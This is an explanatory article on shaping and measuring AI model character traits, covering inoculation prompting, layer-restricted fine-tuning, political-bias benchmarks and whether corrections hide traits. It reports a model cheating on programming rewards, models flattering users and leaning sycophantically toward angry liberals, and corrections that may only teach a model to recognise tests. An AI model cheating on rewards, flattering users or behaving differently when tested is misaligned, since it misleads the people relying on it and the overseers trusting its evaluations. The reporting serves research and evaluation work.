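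An instruction can also work through an association. Tan and colleagues first taught a small Qwen model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. The instruction "You are Bob" then protected the model against learning Spanish about as well as a direct request for Spanish did. An equivalent instruction about Alice, who wrote in capitals, was less effective. If a model already associates hippies with spirituality, craft beer and left-wing politics, the instruction "You are a hippie" might block all three. Nobody has tested this, and it might also remove some of the warmth that the model associates with hippies.

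Developers have to know which trait to name, and small differences in wording matter. Instructions that mentioned malice worked better for models trained on insecure code than those that mentioned only evil. Models inoculated while learning insecure code also sometimes became malicious again when told "You write secure code", and Tan and colleagues could not explain why. Inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish made it less likely to write in capitals, which the researchers wanted it to learn.

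Tan and colleagues tested inoculation only in training on example answers. Zhao and colleagues tested it while rewarding Qwen3-4B for solving programming problems, in a setup where the model could cheat. When given the training instruction, the model cheated in 43% of its answers with inoculation and 50% without. Under two of the four instructions tested, the inoculated model was also less accurate than before training.

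### Training only the last layers

Developers can also restrict which parts of the network they train. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* trained five models to give unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, then counted unsafe answers on other subjects, such as cooking and home repairs. It separately trained models to flatter users who asked about law or medicine.

Let $p_{\text{in}}$ be the share of unsafe answers on the trained subject and $p_{\text{out}}$ the share on another subject. The researchers used the inverse of the normal curve's cumulative distribution, $\Phi^{-1}$, to turn each share into a position on a bell curve, where 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The results then lay close to a straight line:

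$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}})\approx\alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

In an invented case with $\alpha=-1$ and $\beta=1$, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would give unsafe repair advice 16% of the time. A second model that gives unsafe medical advice 84% of the time would give unsafe repair advice 50% of the time, but only 31% if the slope $\beta$ were 0.5.

Different model families followed roughly the same line for a given pair of subjects. The researchers could therefore estimate the results of a model left out of the calculation, much more accurately for flattery (a median $R^2$ of 0.94) than for unsafe advice (0.67). There were exceptions, such as one pair of subjects for which OLMo 3 had a slope of 0.16 while the other models' slopes ranged from 0.39 to 0.66.

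Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the penalty on large adjustments mostly strengthened or weakened the wanted and carried-over traits together. These settings affect how much the model learns, but not which layers training can change. A developer who uses them to reduce unsafe repair advice will usually also weaken what the model learned about medicine.

Training only the last three layers did change the slope, which was lower than for the first three layers in all ten pairs of subjects. Between medical and repair advice, for example, it was 0.37 for the last three layers and 0.63 for the first three. A model could therefore learn the behaviour well on one subject with less of it spreading to the others.

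Models flattered users about as often on new subjects as on the trained one, whichever layers the researchers trained. The researchers suggest that flattery spreads so easily that training on one subject affects all subjects alike. They do not know why the depth of the trained layers matters for unsafe advice. Steering a model towards unsafe advice at different layers did not produce the same pattern.

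Kindness probably behaves more like flattery, since both are ways of treating a user and can apply to any subject. The study also measured how one trait spreads between subjects, whereas developers of a kind assistant want kindness to spread to every subject without the assistant also taking on a religion or a political party. If training only the last layers did confine kindness to the subjects used in training, the assistant might be kind when discussing recipes but cold when a user is grieving.

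### Describing the character

A model given only a short list of traits fills in the rest of the character from stereotypes. Developers can specify more of the character themselves, and they may not need sample conversations to do it. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model used German, although its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so. Training a model on statements that the Assistant has no religion or political party might work the same way.

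Anthropic has done something like this for politics. Its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists character traits the company has used in training since early 2024. One trait is answering so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. Another is respecting "traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive viewpoints". During training, the company rewards replies that better match these traits.

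The published list covers politics but not favourite films or beer, so a model could still take those preferences from stereotypes. The descriptions also bring their own associations. For example, Claude is meant to seem "thoughtful and fair to everyone", which a model might associate with a university-educated moderate. Anthropic calls the process experimental and doesn't compare models trained with and without these traits, so their effect is unknown.

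### How OpenAI and Anthropic test for political bias

Both companies published tests of political bias in late 2025. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each ranging from an angry liberal one to an angry conservative one. GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 to 1 on five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
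- amplifying the user's anger
- giving political opinions as its own
- covering only one side
- refusing without a good reason

The GPT-5 models had bias scores about 30% lower than those of earlier models, including o3 (0.138) and GPT-4o (0.107). Neutral questions produced little bias. Angry liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than angry conservative ones did, which could be a form of sycophancy towards liberal users.

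OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. That figure includes answers about recipes and code, so it is a poor measure of how often political answers are biased.

Anthropic's test uses pairs of requests, such as one for an essay defending the Republicans' healthcare policy and another for one defending the Democrats'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded 1,350 pairs on whether both replies were equally helpful, whether they acknowledged opposing views and whether the model refused. On even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

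Anthropic has a conflict of interest when its own model, Sonnet 4.5, grades competitors' models, but other graders mostly agreed with it. GPT-5 gave the same verdict on even-handedness as Sonnet 4.5 in 92% of cases, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time. The graders differed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

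Claude also ran with a system prompt (standing instructions) that told it to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Anthropic says such instructions can make a noticeable difference, so Claude's score doesn't show how much its training alone achieved.

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) returned to the subject before the US midterms. *Anthropic Publishes Election Safeguard Benchmarks Ahead of US Midterms* reports April 2026 scores of 96% for Sonnet 4.6 and 95% for Opus 4.7. Anthropic reported when it released Sonnet 5 that the model performed similarly to its predecessors on questions about bias and integrity. With scores this close to 100%, the test can no longer show much improvement.

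Anthropic concentrated on American politics, while *Poli-Bias* (2026) gave models legally equivalent disputes involving different countries and subtracted the differences found in a control condition. Two Qwen3.5 models had the largest remaining gaps. They rejected the premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3% and 14.2% of pairs, compared with at most 2.8% for the other models. Excluding those pairs made both models look much more even-handed, so a test that ignores these rejections can miss much of the unequal treatment.

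*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) uses four requests per topic, asking separately how good and how bad the left-wing and right-wing positions are. This can expose a model that praises both sides equally but criticises only one.

Some researchers now use these tests for training as well. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) generated 3,240 new pairs of requests in the categories of Anthropic's test and labelled the target answers by editorial perspective, so that adding the label "UNBIASED" later would produce more even-handed answers. A control group had shuffled labels, to check whether the labels' meaning mattered. If many developers train on material like this, a high score on Anthropic's test will become weaker evidence that a model is even-handed on other requests.

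A model can also score well on even-handedness and still have a political lean, just as a good speechwriter can write for either party and still vote for one of them. For example, a model could score 95% on Anthropic's test and give mostly Democratic answers to a voter survey.

### Whether correction removes a trait or hides it

Löhr and colleagues argue that training on human ratings can create a "veneer of cultivated neutrality" over the raters' own outlook. If a correction only hides a trait, it should work better on questions that obviously test for the trait than on indirect ones.

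Their study compared the two kinds of question, which they call explicit and implicit. In the explicit version, models took the Political Compass Test in English while playing, for example, a French speaker. In the implicit version, they took it in French with no persona. Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed when it played a French speaker, but it moved 0.24 to the economic right and 0.22 towards authoritarianism when the test was in French. GPT-4.1 mini moved right in both Czech versions, by 0.26 when it played a Czech speaker and by 0.49 when the test was in Czech. The Llama models changed little overall, and some of Llama 4's implicit shifts were smaller than its explicit ones.

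Löhr and colleagues did not test any model before and after a correction, so they cannot show that a correction hid anything, even though Gemini's results look as if training suppressed a stereotype only where it is easy to recognise. Debevc and colleagues concluded that such differences between languages reflect drift in the scores rather than distinct cultural reasoning. French text may also express different politics from English text, regardless of any stereotype the model has about French speakers.

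Other experiments give more direct evidence that traits survive. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* concludes that later training mostly strengthens or weakens a trait's expression, and that most of the suppression happens during direct preference optimization. Inoculated models can also show the unwanted trait again when given certain instructions. System prompts, too, can leave a trait partly in place. When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to accept every harmful request and then instructed it to refuse them, it still accepted 26%.

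Removing a trait completely may be neither possible nor desirable. An assistant that could no longer represent a devout Buddhist, for example, could not write one into a novel. Most users only need the trait to stay out of answers where it doesn't belong. Hidden traits matter more if they return in another language, in a long conversation or after a customer fine-tunes the model. To check for hidden traits, a company could ask the same explicit and implicit questions before and after a correction. If only the explicit answers changed, the correction probably taught the model to recognise the test.

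### Who decides which traits to remove

All of these methods require someone to decide which traits are unwanted. Some traits may follow from the target trait, as Hagendorff argues left-wing views follow from harmlessness. One way to check is to ask whether a person could fully have the target trait without the other one. Many kind people are conservative, don't believe in God or don't care about craft beer, so developers can remove those associations without making the assistant less kind. It is harder to imagine a compassionate person who doesn't mind a caged hen's suffering, though many farmers would dispute what that implies about farming.

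Honesty leads to similar disputes. Anthropic wants Claude to be factually accurate and to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, so someone has to judge where a consensus exists. The company gives up some accuracy to look balanced if it treats a settled question as open, and takes a side if it treats an open one as settled.

Companies currently make most of these decisions, and they do so under political pressure. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic publicised its work on neutrality while the Trump administration was intensifying a campaign against "woke AI". Few politicians complain about a model having an educated professional's taste in films, so a company in that position has a stronger reason to look for left-wing traits.

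Companies could leave more of the choice to users. Anthropic already lets customers who build products on Claude configure it to reflect their values, within its usage policy. But an assistant that learned from a user's ratings would also pick up traits the user hadn't knowingly chosen. In the experiments on political sorting, feedback from Democrats and Republicans changed models' answers even on issues the feedback had never covered.
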